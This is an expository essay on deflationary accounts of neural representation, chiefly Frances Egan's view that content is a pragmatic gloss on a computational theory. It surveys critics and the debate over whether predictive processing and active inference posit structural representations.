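# Deflationary accounts of representation in predictive processing and active inference

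## What it means for a brain state to represent, and how the predictive brain is supposed to work

Neuroscientists routinely describe brain states as representing things in the world. In 1959, for example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported neurons in the cat's visual cortex that respond selectively to a slit of light at a particular orientation. When such a neuron fires with an edge in view, scientists say that it represents the edge. Deflationary accounts of representation keep this way of talking but deny that it depends on any special relation between the neuron and the edge. Some of the recent debate about these accounts concerns predictive processing and active inference, two closely related theories on which the brain predicts its sensory input and uses the mismatches both to perceive and to act.

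### Vehicle, content and four demands

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle from the content in the claim that a neuron represents an edge. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, here the cell's firing, which has a rate and a location in the cortex. The content is what the firing is about, or how it presents things as being, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. Here the content is roughly that there is an edge at a certain angle in a certain part of the visual field. Robins and De Brigard, in *Introduction to the Topical Collection ‘Locating Representations in the Brain’*, also distinguish the content from the object represented, since a thought about the Tooth Fairy has content although no such object exists.

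A theory of content has to explain how a vehicle gets its content, and philosophers usually make four demands on it. The theory should fit the way scientists use representations in their explanations. It should allow for misrepresentation, in which a state presents things as other than they are. It should assign determinate contents, so that a cell represents an edge rather than an assortment of things that happen to excite it. Finally, it should explain meaning in terms that don't already presuppose meaning.

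These demands are hard to meet together. Suppose someone is going down an unfamiliar staircase in poor light. A dark stripe in the carpet sets off their edge-sensitive cells, and they lower a foot for a step that is not there. We would like to say that the visual system misrepresented the stripe as the edge of a step. But if a state means whatever causes it, the firing means "edge of a step or stripe in the carpet", because stripes cause it too, and so it was correct. Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, makes this argument with dogs and sheep and adds a further difficulty. The pattern of light on the retina is a closer cause of the firing than either the step or the stripe. If the cells represent that pattern, the firing was again correct, and the person stumbled even though nothing was misrepresented.

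Correlation does no better than causation. Robins and De Brigard observe that activity in certain cells of a frog makes it more probable that a fly is nearby, but it is more probable still that there is a fly or an eagle, and nobody thinks the cells represent "fly or eagle". A theorist cannot appeal to convention either. The sign ">" means "greater than" because people use it that way, but people's capacity to mean things is part of what a theory of neural content is supposed to explain. Robins and De Brigard review the main theories and find that the more strictly a theory keeps to natural relations such as causes and correlations, the less of ordinary meaning it captures.

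### What makes a state a representation at all

Even if someone explained how the cell gets its content, Ramsey (2007) argues in *Representation Reconsidered* that they would still need to explain what the state does in the system that makes it a representation and not just a cause. He calls this the job description challenge. A reliable response is not enough. For example, skin darkens with exposure to the sun, and one can infer something about past sunshine from a tan, but we would not ordinarily say that the tan represents the sun.

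Ramsey uses a compass to separate the question of what makes something function as a representation from the question of what determines its content. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, which explains what it indicates. But it functions as a representation because a traveller consults it to find out about direction. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that anyone uses a compass to navigate. The tan also depends on its cause, but nothing in the patient's body uses it as a sign of that cause. A doctor might read the tan as a sign of a holiday, but then the use is the doctor's.

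The brain contains no traveller, which makes the challenge hard to meet. If a theorist puts an inner reader in the traveller's place, the reader's own understanding goes unexplained. If the theorist drops the reader and counts every state that responds reliably to something as a representation, then representations are nearly everywhere. A firing pin reliably links a gun's trigger to the shot, and designers put it there for that reason, yet it represents nothing. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, notes that on Ramsey's argument the same is true of the edge detectors of the visual cortex. They would be causal relays, and calling them representations would explain nothing more.

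Ramsey argues that the dispute over what counts as a representation is more than verbal. He imagines a theorist who proposes a representational theory of disease, in which the "representations" turn out to be viruses and bacteria. These would explain illness, but as infectious agents, and calling them representations would add nothing. Likewise, a neural state counts as a representation only if its serving as one is part of the explanation. In Ramsey's view, older theories that treat thinking as computation over symbols mostly pass this test, while much of connectionism and neuroscience fails it.

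Sprevak challenges the verdict on edge detectors. He replies that scientists take such a cell to be part of a wider internal model, and that they explain why a person gets down the stairs safely by supposing that activity in the cell stands in for an edge when the system works out what to do. That seems to me the better reply, though it still has to be shown that the model does stand in for things in this way. Another reply, in *Representation Re-construed*, restricts natural representations to systems that we construe as organisms. This rules out the firing pin, but it is less clear that it rules out the tan, since skin belongs to an organism.

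Nearly all these examples concern states that describe how things are. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, extends the challenge to directive states, which shape what a system does. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle more likely to contract, but on her account the firing is a mere trigger and does not represent an order to contract. She counts a state as a directive representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours as conditions vary. This restriction matters for theories of movement, where researchers readily speak of "commands".

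In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin (2012) raise a more basic worry, which they call the hard problem of content. The problem is to explain how anything in nature, described without presupposing meaning, could have content that can be true or false and can refer to things. Roberts (2013) explains in a review of the book that a reliable correlation between edges and a cell's firing lets us predict when the cell will fire, but doesn't establish what, if anything, the firing means. Defenders of content who appeal to information therefore face a dilemma. If information is only correlation, it is not yet content, and if it is something more, an irreducible feature of certain physical systems, nobody has explained it. Hutto and Myin conclude that basic minds have no content, and that content arises only with language and shared social practices.

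Roberts points out that this conclusion makes it difficult to distinguish seeing the staircase correctly from having an illusion about it, since illusion is usually explained as misrepresentation, which requires content. He also finds little explanation in the book of how language could supply what biology cannot. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, similarly argues that Hutto and Myin apply a double standard. Applied evenly, their requirements would either allow basic minds to have content or deny it to speakers too. He also holds that naturalistic theories of meaning solved the problem long ago by drawing on more than correlation. The charge of inconsistency is the stronger of his two points, because it is still disputed whether the existing theories succeed, and the trade-off that Robins and De Brigard describe gives some reason to doubt that they do.

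### Four positions

Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from all this.

- **Realism** holds that neural representations really exist and that science needs them. Much of neuroscience tacitly assumes it. Realists still owe an account of content that meets the four demands.
- **Eliminativism** holds that science should do without neural representations. Ramsey is an eliminativist about a large part of cognitive science, and Hutto and Myin are eliminativists about basic minds.
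- **Fictionalism** treats talk of neural representations as a useful fiction. A scientist can say that the cell represents an edge, and organise good experiments around the idea, without believing that the brain contains any such thing.
- **Deflationism** holds that calling a state a representation presupposes no special relation between the state and what it is about. In Frances Egan's version, the theory proper assigns only mathematical content, and talk of edges is an informal gloss on it.

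The last two positions, fictionalism and deflationism, are easy to confuse because both keep the vocabulary of representation without its metaphysical commitments. A fictionalist withholds belief from the sentence "this cell represents an edge", whereas a deflationist can accept it because they take it to claim fairly little.

### How the predictive brain is supposed to work

According to predictive processing, the brain's basic task is to minimise prediction error, the mismatch between the sensory input it expects and the input it gets. A "prediction" here is a statistical estimate, which may be of present rather than future input and need not involve conscious guessing.

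The estimates come from a generative model, which Facchin describes as a probabilistic mapping from hidden causes to the sensory signals they produce. For the person on the staircase, the hidden causes include the height of the steps, the lighting and the position of the feet. Given values for these, the model predicts what the person will see and the pressures they will feel. Perception uses the same mapping in reverse, from signals to causes. The brain adjusts its estimate of the causes until the predicted signals match the actual ones as closely as possible. The resulting estimate is what the person perceives, such as a step of a certain height in a certain place.

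The model has layers. A high layer's state might correspond roughly to "staircase", a middle layer's to a row of evenly spaced edges, and a low layer's to a detailed pattern of light and dark. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it. Only the unpredicted part of that activity travels upwards, where it prompts the higher layer to revise its prediction.

A network that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built in 1999 suggests how this might work in the visual cortex. After training on natural images, its first layer had learned to respond to edges and bars. Like some real neurons, some of its units responded strongly to a short bar but stopped responding when the bar extended beyond their own patch of the image. As Facchin explains, a long bar is easy to predict from its surroundings, so little error remains to be signalled. When Rao and Ballard blocked the predictions from the higher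 layer, the effect disappeared. A simulation cannot show that the cortex works this way, but if it does, some of the cells that scientists describe as representing edges are responding to whatever part of an edge the rest of the system failed to predict, which makes it less clear what their firing represents.

In predictive processing, the brain weights prediction errors by their expected precision, an estimate of how reliable the signal is. The higher an error's expected precision, the more it changes the brain's predictions. In poor light, for example, the eyes are an unreliable guide to where a step ends, so a walker does well to rely more on the regular spacing of the stairs so far, or on the feel of the foot. Facchin applies the idea to an experiment in which students listened to white noise after being told that it contained a barely audible recording of "White Christmas". About a third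 reported hearing the song. On this account, they expected a poor signal, so the mismatch between the song and the noise had little effect. The result fits the theory, but some students may have reported the song only because the experimenters had told them it was there.

The brain can also reduce error by changing its input instead of its predictions, and this is how active inference explains action. Before the walker's foot moves, the brain predicts how the leg will feel when it reaches the next step. The leg does not feel like that yet, so there is an error, and reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the predicted sensations arrive. Meanwhile, sensory signals indicate that the leg is still. If the brain gave these signals full weight, it would correct its prediction and the person would not move, so it has to lower their precision briefly.

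Goals work in the same way. The model assigns a high probability to the sensations the walker would have on arriving safely at the bottom, so the walker pursues that goal by acting to make the model's predictions come true. Theorists call such built-in expectations prior preferences. Active inference treats perception and action as two ways of lowering a single quantity, variational free energy, which is closely related to prediction error.

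Much of this remains unsettled, including how neurons encode probabilities and whether the evidence for predictive processing is conclusive. The theory's vocabulary also invites a representational reading, since models, predictions and errors all seem to be about something. Facchin acknowledges the appeal of this reading but rejects it, arguing that a generative model is a control structure that embodies a practical skill. A prediction error is a difference between two signals, whereas a misrepresentation is a failure to present the world as it is. Someone who wrongly expects a staircase to have one more step is already misrepresenting it while their foot is in the air and everything feels as predicted. The large prediction error occurs afterwards, when the foot lands with a jolt.

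The disputed claim, made by three theorists of active inference in 2020, is that an organism's internal states have a modest, mathematical kind of meaning because the theory pairs them with probabilities over external states. These external states are fictive, meaning that they are hypotheses of a generative model and may correspond to nothing real. On this proposal, such meaning doesn't require instruction-like motor commands, because action realises preferences about sensory data, and internal states acquire their meaning through histories of such action.

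## Egan's argument that content is a gloss on the theory

Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, has defended a deflationary account of representation in a long series of papers and, most fully, in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Egan, in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), states it in three claims:

1. Calling a mental or neural state a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about.
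2. Content is not essential to a state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
3. People always attribute content for some purpose. The attribution is a gloss, an informal description of features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

On this view, an edge-sensitive cell in the visual cortex is real and helps someone walk down a staircase. Scientists add, for good reasons, the interpretation that its firing means "edge" when they explain how it helps.

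### The adder

Egan's simplest example is an adding machine. Suppose it adds 53 and 47. Entering the numbers puts its circuits into two physical states, p1 and p2, which cause a third, p3. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), Egan uses two mappings to link such states to arithmetic. The first, the realization function, maps the physical states to computational states s1, s2 and s3, ignoring differences that don't affect how the machine works, such as a small fluctuation in voltage. The second, the interpretation function, maps the computational states to the numbers 53, 47 and 100.

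| Level | In the adder | What connects the items |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 53, 47 → 100 | Addition |
| Computational states | s1, s2 → s3 | Causation, described abstractly |
| Physical states | p1, p2 → p3 | Causation |

The calculator computes addition because, over a wide enough range of numbers, the states assigned to n and m cause the state assigned to n + m. The numbers themselves cause nothing. In Egan's terms, the computational states are vehicles, and the numbers are their mathematical content.

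If the same circuit is used in a shop's till, the shopkeeper will say that its states stand for prices. In a turnstile they would stand for visitors, although the circuit does the same adding. Egan calls this further, task-specific content "cognitive content" and assigns it to the gloss.

### Marr's edge detector and the five parts of a theory

Her main biological example comes from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. Marr described a filter that takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and computes how the intensity changes across the image. As Egan stresses in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), Marr identified the filter by the mathematical function it computes, the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

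∇²(G ∗ I)

Here I is the intensity at each point and G is a bell-shaped curve. Combining the two replaces each intensity with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which smooths away specks. The Laplacian, ∇², then measures how quickly the slope of the intensity is changing.

A row of eight points with intensities 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50 and 50 shows why this is useful, even without the smoothing. The steps between neighbours are 0, 0, 10, 20, 10, 0 and 0, and the changes from one step to the next are 0, 10, 10, −10, −10 and 0. These changes go from positive to negative between the fourth and fifth points, where the intensity rises most steeply. Marr's model uses such sign changes, called zero-crossings, to find edges.

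The filter is only one ingredient of an explanation of seeing. What Egan calls the computational theory proper has five parts:

- **The function** that the mechanism computes, here the Laplacian of a Gaussian.
- **The algorithms**, the step-by-step procedures for computing it.
- **The structures** on which the algorithms operate, such as an array of intensity values.
- **The processes** that transform these structures, and ultimately the way neurons carry them out.
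- **The ecological component**, which consists of facts about the organism's normal surroundings. In ours, when sharp changes of intensity coincide at several scales, there is probably a physical boundary at that place, such as the edge of an object or a change of surface colour.

Egan argues that these five parts are enough to explain why the organism usually succeeds and why it occasionally fails. Edges appear in the ecological component, but only as one of two correlated things. The theory does not include the claim that some structure *represents* an edge.

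The first four parts describe the filter without regard to where it is. It would compute the same function in an ear, or on a planet where light behaved differently. Egan makes the same point about reaching for an object. In a theory by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target to find how far and in which direction the hand must move. A sailor who knows the positions of his ship and a buried treasure relative to his home port can plot a course by the same subtraction.

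This gives Egan an account of error. When a dark stripe in a stair carpet sets off the filter, the filter computes the same function as always, so it has made no mathematical mistake. (It could make one if it malfunctioned.) But the person has failed to find the step, and relative to that task we can say the visual system misrepresented the stripe as the edge of a step.

### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

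Egan keeps cognitive content out of the theory proper mainly because natural relations don't settle what that content is. Her standard example is the frog, which flicks out its tongue at small dark moving things, usually flies. Some state of the frog's visual system triggers the strike, and philosophers disagree about whether that state represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing.

The choice matters if an experimenter rolls a pellet past the frog. The frog made a mistake if the state means "fly" or "food", but it saw correctly if the state means "small dark moving thing", even though the pellet isn't food.

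Causal relations don't determine which content is correct here, just as they didn't for the edge-sensitive cell. Evolutionary function doesn't either, because the ancestors that left offspring were at once catching flies, getting fed and responding to small dark things. Nor does structural similarity, since a set of internal states will resemble many different things in structure. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi 2026), a review of Egan's book, describes a current version of the dispute, about toads. Karen Neander takes the toad's state to represent a moving wormlike stimulus, and Nicholas Shea takes it to represent a nutritious flying object.

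Scientists nevertheless attribute definite contents, and Egan thinks their purposes determine which ones. Someone studying the frog's place in the pond will describe the content as "fly". Someone asking how the behaviour keeps the frog alive will say "food", and someone working out how the visual mechanism operates will say "small dark moving thing".

The correlations and causal roles in the theory proper limit which contents theorists can assign, and theorists' interests determine which of the remaining candidates they choose. Nobody could reasonably interpret the frog's state as representing the Dow Jones index, for example, because it doesn't track the market.

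### What the gloss is for

Egan sees a use for the gloss even if the theory proper already explains the frog's success, because what we wanted explained was described in terms of meaning from the start. We asked how a person sees where the steps are, and even a complete account of filters and zero-crossings doesn't mention seeing. The gloss connects that account to our question. It also lets us classify the mechanism's runs as accurate or mistaken, and it helps researchers keep track of what a long process is doing at each stage. Before a theory is finished, a content can serve as a placeholder. A researcher may call a structure an "edge" detector long before anyone knows which cells are involved or what they compute.

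Egan illustrates the role of the audience with a story about a textbook. A visual mechanism on Earth tracks edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, a physically identical mechanism tracks shadows, which helps its owner see. A publisher wants one edition for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property covering edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers need an appendix to learn how they see edges. The mathematics was the same in every edition, and only the gloss changed to suit the readers. Egan's critics dispute the story's assumption that the two mechanisms are of the same kind despite tracking different things.

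### How this differs from fictionalism

Fictionalists treat talk of neural representations as a useful fiction, which Orlandi compares to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets. The view is attractive because, if no cell means anything, philosophers no longer have to explain how one could. Mark Sprevak examined the position in a 2013 paper but did not endorse it.

Fictionalists have to explain why thinking of cells as representing places or edges has led researchers to discoveries, since a story with no basis in fact would be a poor guide. The natural explanation is that the story matches the real causal organisation of the brain, which brings fictionalism close to Egan's view.

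Egan objects to fictionalism on the grounds that fictional objects cannot cause anything, whereas representations are supposed to play causal roles. This objection works against someone who treats the whole representation, including its vehicle, as a fiction, but it is less effective against a fictionalist who accepts that the cells and their causal roles are real and treats only the content as invented. Michael Kirchhoff, a philosopher who denies that brains literally compute, remarks in *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan* that her quarantined cognitive content is akin to fictionalism.

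Egan still differs from fictionalists about truth. In her book she compares attributing content to measuring. When we say that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, nothing in the water is a number, but the statement isn't a fiction, because the water's temperature really is at that point on the scale. Likewise, once a theorist has adopted a gloss for some purpose, a state really does meet or fail its accuracy conditions, whereas for a fictionalist it does so only in the story.

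A weakness of the comparison is that switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit never changes how hot the water is, but switching between "fly" and "small dark moving thing" changes whether the frog was wrong about the pellet. Egan can reply that the frog was wrong relative to one task and right relative to another, but many realists will feel that this doesn't address their question.

### Whether indeterminacy makes content depend on the theorist

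*CfP for a Symposium on Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Aizawa, 2025) announces a symposium on the book in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* for the last quarter of 2026, with invited commentaries from Zoe Drayson, Alex Grzankowski, Manolo Martínez, Tobias Schlicht with Krys Dołęga, and Sprevak. Critics have already strongly challenged the frog example.

Orlandi, like Ramsey in *Defending Representation Realism* (2020), finds the argument from indeterminacy unpersuasive. If we can't specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. We may not know enough, or the content may be coarser than any English phrase, in which case "fly" and "food" are both too precise.

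*Content Pragmatism Defended* (Coelho Mollo 2017) defends a view close to Egan's, called content pragmatism, but accepts a related objection from Neander. The objection is that a realist can let scientists describe a state's content differently for different purposes, as long as at least one description is correct. The pragmatist therefore has to make the stronger claim that there is no fact about what a state represents beyond the practice of attributing content to it, and the frog example does not establish this.

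Coelho Mollo's case for the stronger claim rests on what Neander calls the argument from despair. He argues that after some forty years of effort, theories that ground content in natural relations still leave it indeterminate or imply that representations exist in far too many places. These failures are a reason to look for alternatives, but they may only show that the problem is hard. He recognises this, and says that a successful naturalistic theory would remove most of the motivation for content pragmatism.

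Egan's second argument is that Marr's filter could have served hearing instead of sight, so its visual content isn't essential to it. Orlandi replies that this begs the question because it assumes that a filter in the ear would be the same kind of thing, which is an open issue. An aneroid barometer can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and what it measures depends on the system it is part of.

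Ramsey similarly argues, and Coelho Mollo concedes, that a mechanism can have a definite content in the animal in which it evolved even if it would have had a different content elsewhere. To answer the objection, pragmatists would have to show that the contents scientists attribute to a state vary with the task and the scientists' purposes, even within one species in one environment. Coelho Mollo regards this as largely an empirical hypothesis and notes that it fits theories on which the brain reuses the same circuits for many tasks.

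Mathematical content has also drawn criticism. Orlandi wonders whether it deserves to be called content, since it amounts to a mapping between a mathematical description and a physical system. Coelho Mollo drops it as an unnecessary complication. Egan sees little point in asking whether neural structures really represent vectors, because the attribution follows from describing the mechanism as computing a certain function. Mathematical content is therefore easy to attribute, but it provides little basis for an account of meaning, which some theorists of active inference want to derive from it.

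### Whether scientists can find vehicles without assigning content

Egan combines pragmatism about content with realism about vehicles. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* (2026), argue that the two don't fit together. Because neural vehicles are not marked out in advance, experimenters find them by looking for activity that correlates with something they take to be its content, such as the onset of a cue or a feature of a stimulus. They then revise their view of the vehicle and the content together, deciding, for instance, that the timing of spikes matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a population of cells rather than a single one. Mace and Roskies conclude that if researchers can find vehicles only by assigning contents, putting those contents outside the theory is a verbal manoeuvre.

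Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, accepts most of this description of how research proceeds. But she holds that the cue or stimulus feature is one of the objective facts that help determine content, not the content itself. The causal relation between that feature and the neural activity belongs to the theory proper. The provisional statement that a cell represents edges is a placeholder that helps researchers form hypotheses, and they may revise it once they know what the cell does.

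Egan had given much the same answer to William Bechtel, who argued from the history of research on navigation in rats. Since the 1970s neuroscientists have found cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place, and others that fire when its head points in a particular direction. Bechtel holds that this research aims to discover what such cells represent. On her account, the achievement is establishing which conditions make a cell fire and how the firing then guides the rat. Once researchers know that, saying "and so it represents the place" adds nothing of theoretical significance.

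Egan is right that a label can be indispensable for finding something without being part of it. A reader of her précis raised a harder question about how a theorist knows which of the many correlations matter without first deciding what the system is doing. Egan answered that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic. The reader replied that pragmatism then extends to the mechanisms too. Mace and Roskies similarly suspect that her view will collapse into either pragmatism or realism about everything.

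However, an interest can guide a search without creating what the search finds. A geologist's interest in oil determines which rocks to survey, but not whether they contain oil. A realist about content will say that our interests likewise don't determine whether a frog's state means "fly" or "food", so Egan needs a reason to treat content differently. The best one available is that experiments can test causal roles. For example, a researcher can silence a group of cells and see whether the rat gets lost. But once all such results are in, it is unclear what further experiment would show that the frog's state means "fly" and not "food".

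*Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), in the journal *Manuscrito*, raises a different problem about vehicles. Egan holds that two physically identical people, one surrounded by water and the other by a chemically different lookalike, are in the same psychological state. On her view, calling one state a thought about water and the other a thought about the lookalike is like giving the same temperature as 212 in Fahrenheit and 100 in Celsius. The review objects that the two numbers denote the same temperature, whereas the two thoughts concern different liquids. This seems to misread the comparison, in which the descriptions of the thoughts correspond to the numbers and the shared internal state corresponds to the temperature. But the objection does show that Egan must explain what makes the internal states the same without mentioning their surroundings. She appeals to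 their causal organisation, so her answer depends largely on whether there is a fact about what that organisation computes.

### Whether brains literally compute

Kirchhoff, in his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), argues that we should give up realism about mathematical content as well as cognitive content. In his view, scientists who say the visual system computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian are confusing a model with the thing modelled. The formula treats the incoming light as continuous and free of noise, requires a calculation over an infinite area, and allows infinite precision. No population of neurons meets these conditions. Physicists use the ideal gas law, which sets the forces between molecules to zero, without supposing that real gases have no such forces. Kirchhoff thinks we should treat the formula for edge detection the same way.

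In the discussion that followed his reply, Egan asked whether a pocket calculator adds. Like a brain, a calculator is a noisy physical object whose states are not numbers, so if idealisation means that brains don't compute, then apparently nothing does. She wrote that "we can't somehow force the mathematics into the world," and asked what computing a function could be, beyond having a causal organisation that one can interpret as computing it.

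Kirchhoff answered that his argument is about biology and doesn't depend on what we say about calculators. He added that it isn't enough for a system to be interpretable as computing a function, because the system must actually compute it.

Egan is more convincing than Kirchhoff on approximation. Kirchhoff himself allows that a computational model may be approximately true, and recordings could support or refute the claim that certain cells compute a finite, noisy approximation of Marr's function. His last point is stronger. Egan herself warns that mappings are easy to find, since with enough ingenuity someone could map many physical processes onto many functions. She requires the mapping to follow real causal transitions over a sufficient range of inputs, which rules out the most contrived cases but may not always leave only one function. If several remain, mathematical content would have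 its own indeterminacy problem.

### How much of representation is left

Hutto and Myin, who deny that basic minds have content, see deflationism as a concession to their side. They present three options: give content up, naturalise it in some new way, or accept it as irreducible. Egan adds a fourth, which is to keep content and confine it to the gloss. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, Hutto and Myin's chapter on such views, replies that this removes the main motive for positing mental representations. If deflationist arguments succeed, they support the conclusion that some cognition has no content.

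Egan responds to similar complaints by arguing that successful reductions always look like this. Biochemistry explains life through processes that involve no vital force, and nobody concludes that the explanation has failed or that organisms are not alive. Coelho Mollo adds that the gloss will never become redundant, because cognitive science aims to explain capacities such as seeing and navigating, which we describe by relating an organism to its surroundings.

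These replies show why scientists can keep talking about representation. But Egan and her opponents may still largely agree about what happens inside a frog, since both hold that the causal explanation is complete without cognitive content.

Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* (2026), has the opposite worry, that deflation will spread too far. She draws on Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished the ordinary picture of people as thinkers with reasons from the scientific picture of the world. Egan writes in her book that representation and content will eventually drop out of a naturalistic explanation. Chirimuuta argues that if scientific explanation admits only causes, that rule already excludes meaning, so the absence of meaning from the explanation is no evidence that meaning is less real. In *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says that we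 needn't choose between the two pictures. She objects to philosophers who mix them by reading ordinary talk of beliefs as an early theory of sentences in the brain. Chirimuuta's argument defends the reality of people's reasons and beliefs, but it gives no special support to the claim that an edge-sensitive cell means something.

Beliefs raise another problem for Egan. A gloss depends on theorists' purposes, and purposes are states with content. Neander objected that the account therefore explains one kind of content by relying on another. Coelho Mollo replied that content pragmatism covers only states below the level of belief, and that a different theory can deal with beliefs. In her 2025 book, however, Egan treats the attribution of beliefs as a gloss too. If a scientist's purposes have content only relative to a gloss, someone must supply that gloss, and the same problem arises for that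 person's purposes. Egan could say that people gloss one another in a shared practice that has no first member, but this would explain how the practice continues and not how it began.

### What argument can settle

Conceptual argument of this kind can establish what scientists commit themselves to when they say that a cell represents an edge. Egan makes a good case that they need not commit themselves to a special relation between the cell and the edge, and her critics have not shown her position to be incoherent. But argument alone can't show that no such relation exists or determine whether the brain contains states with the causal roles a given theory describes.

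Michael Rescorla argues that Bayesian models of perception, which treat perception as statistical inference, are a counterexample to Egan's account. They classify perceptual states as estimates of properties such as an object's shape, so content seems to be part of the theory itself. Egan replies that most of these models don't yet specify the structures and causal processes that carry out the inference. Her slogan is "no vehicles, no representations". She takes no side on whether predictive processing posits representations. By her test, it will if its proponents identify brain states that play the causal roles their models require and assign contents to those states.

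## Whether the brain's predictive model works like a map

Many realists think that predictive processing clearly posits representations. They hold that the brain's generative model represents the world as a map represents a town, by sharing its structure. A traveller with a bad map gets lost because the map doesn't match the streets. On this view, the match is part of the explanation itself, not merely of a gloss on it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski developed their account of structural similarity to go beyond views that treat talk of representation as a gloss or a fiction.

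According to Artiga (2026), another attraction of the map account is that it lets realists agree with Ramsey that mere detectors represent nothing and still defend representation elsewhere in the brain.

### What a structural representation has to do

Three dots on a map might stand for three villages, with the distances between the dots proportional to the distances between the villages. More generally, a vehicle is structurally similar to a target if at least some of its parts pair off one to one with parts of the target, and the same pattern of relations holds among both sets of parts. The relations themselves can differ, so three brain cells ordered by firing rate could match three hills ordered by height.

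Similarity alone doesn't make one thing represent another. Almost any two things are similar in some respect, and a map's villages resemble the map as much as it resembles them, but they don't represent it. Realists therefore require the similarity to be exploitable, a condition they take from Nicholas Shea. As Facchin explains in *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, this condition has two parts. First, the relations among the vehicle's parts must systematically affect what the system does. Second, the target must matter to the system's task functions, which are the outputs it is supposed to produce because of selection, learning or design. A crack in the ceiling that happens to follow the course of a river meets neither condition.

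Paweł Gładziejewski combined these ideas into four conditions, and Williams (2017) argues in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* that generative models meet all of them.

The first is shared structure. If rain makes leaves wet and wet leaves make a path slippery, the model's states for rain, leaves and slipperiness should influence one another in the same pattern. In the brain, the strengths of connections between neurons would encode these dependencies.

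The second is that the structure guides action. An animal can bring about the sensations it predicts only if its model is accurate enough about what depends on what. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski conclude that the similarity is causally relevant to the animal's success.

Third, the model can run offline, as a traveller can plan a route at home. Williams argues that the model's hypotheses, including those about what will happen next, control behaviour, so the animal isn't simply reacting to the current stimulus.

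The fourth is detectable error. Realists need only claim that prediction errors are evidence of a mismatch between model and world, and that the brain uses them to correct the model. They can accept that a prediction error is not itself a misrepresentation.

Williams thinks the brain's model represents only the features of the environment that matter for keeping the body within survivable limits. This helps him answer critics who argue that brains evolved to guide action and not to copy the world, because a map can be made for a specific purpose and include only what serves it.

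Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy defend a similar position. Facchin reports that they treat the whole generative model as the representation, with priors and predictions as its parts, and that they have proposed a mathematical measure of misrepresentation.

### A model and a mere bias

A small case makes the realists' claim easier to see. Gładziejewski's *Predictive processing, implicit and explicit* describes an animal that has to estimate the size of a piece of food from one noisy light signal. One part of its circuitry encodes the size it expects and another encodes its current estimate. The estimate generates a predicted signal. The circuitry then adjusts the estimate using two errors: the difference between the estimate and the expected size, and the difference between the predicted and actual signals.

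In the simplest version, where the signal equals the size plus noise, the estimate settles at an average weighted by reliability:

φ = (v/Σₚ + s/Σₛ) / (1/Σₚ + 1/Σₛ)

Here φ is the estimate, v the expected size, s the signal, and Σₚ and Σₛ the variances of the expectation and the signal. Suppose the animal expects 3 centimetres and the signal indicates 5. If both are equally reliable, the estimate settles at 4. If poor light makes the signal's variance three times as large, it settles at 3.5.

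Gładziejewski contrasts this circuit with the retina. Many of the retina's output cells fire when the light at the centre of their patch differs from the light around it. Nothing in the retina estimates what caused the light, and the cells' signals don't correct any hypothesis. Because small patches of natural images usually have uniform brightness, one could say that the retina "predicts" uniformity and that these cells signal errors, but Gładziejewski accepts that this is best read as a way of describing a processing bias. He thinks the brain may use both kinds of mechanism, perhaps with a fast sweep of biased processing followed by a slower phase that uses an explicit model, though he calls this speculative.

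With only one hidden cause, there is hardly any structure for the food circuit to share with the world. Gładziejewski says the case for structural representation becomes clearer in realistic models with many interacting causes, so the realist argument depends on brains having such models.

### Downey's case for doing without representations

Adrian Downey argued in 2018 that predictive processing doesn't need representations. Following Ramsey and Orlandi, he took its main posits one at a time and asked whether calling them representations explains anything.

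Downey regards prediction and error signals as causal relays because they pass only between neighbouring levels of the brain's hierarchy. Priors and likelihoods make some neural responses more probable than others, but a simple bias can do this too. The pump in a garden fountain, for example, keeps most of the water in the lower bowl, and nobody thinks the pump represents where the water should be.

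The remaining candidate is the winning hypothesis, the one with the highest probability given the sensory evidence. Orlandi accepts that this is a representation, because it concerns distant things, can occur in their absence and helps in planning. Downey replies that this argument assumes the mind is confined to the brain. If cognition includes the body and its surroundings, as ecological and enactive theorists hold, an animal is in direct contact with what it perceives and doesn't need an internal representation of it.

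Downey grants that scientists can't always avoid representational language, and treats it as make-believe when they can't. He compares it to a child's game in which soap bubbles are spaceships escaping over the garden fence. The child can use the game to keep an accurate count of the bubbles that get away. In the same way, a neuroscientist who imagines the brain testing hypotheses can keep track of real causal changes in groups of neurons. Downey concludes that researchers needn't look for the neural basis of the representational parts of their models.

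The best realist reply is that Downey examines the model's parts separately and overlooks the model as a whole. A single dot on a map doesn't look much like a representation either. Kiefer and Hohwy make this point against arguments of this type, and Gładziejewski adds that a circuit isn't a detector just because its estimate correlates with the size of the food. Whether it is one depends on how the correlation arises, and here a model produces it by correcting its own errors.

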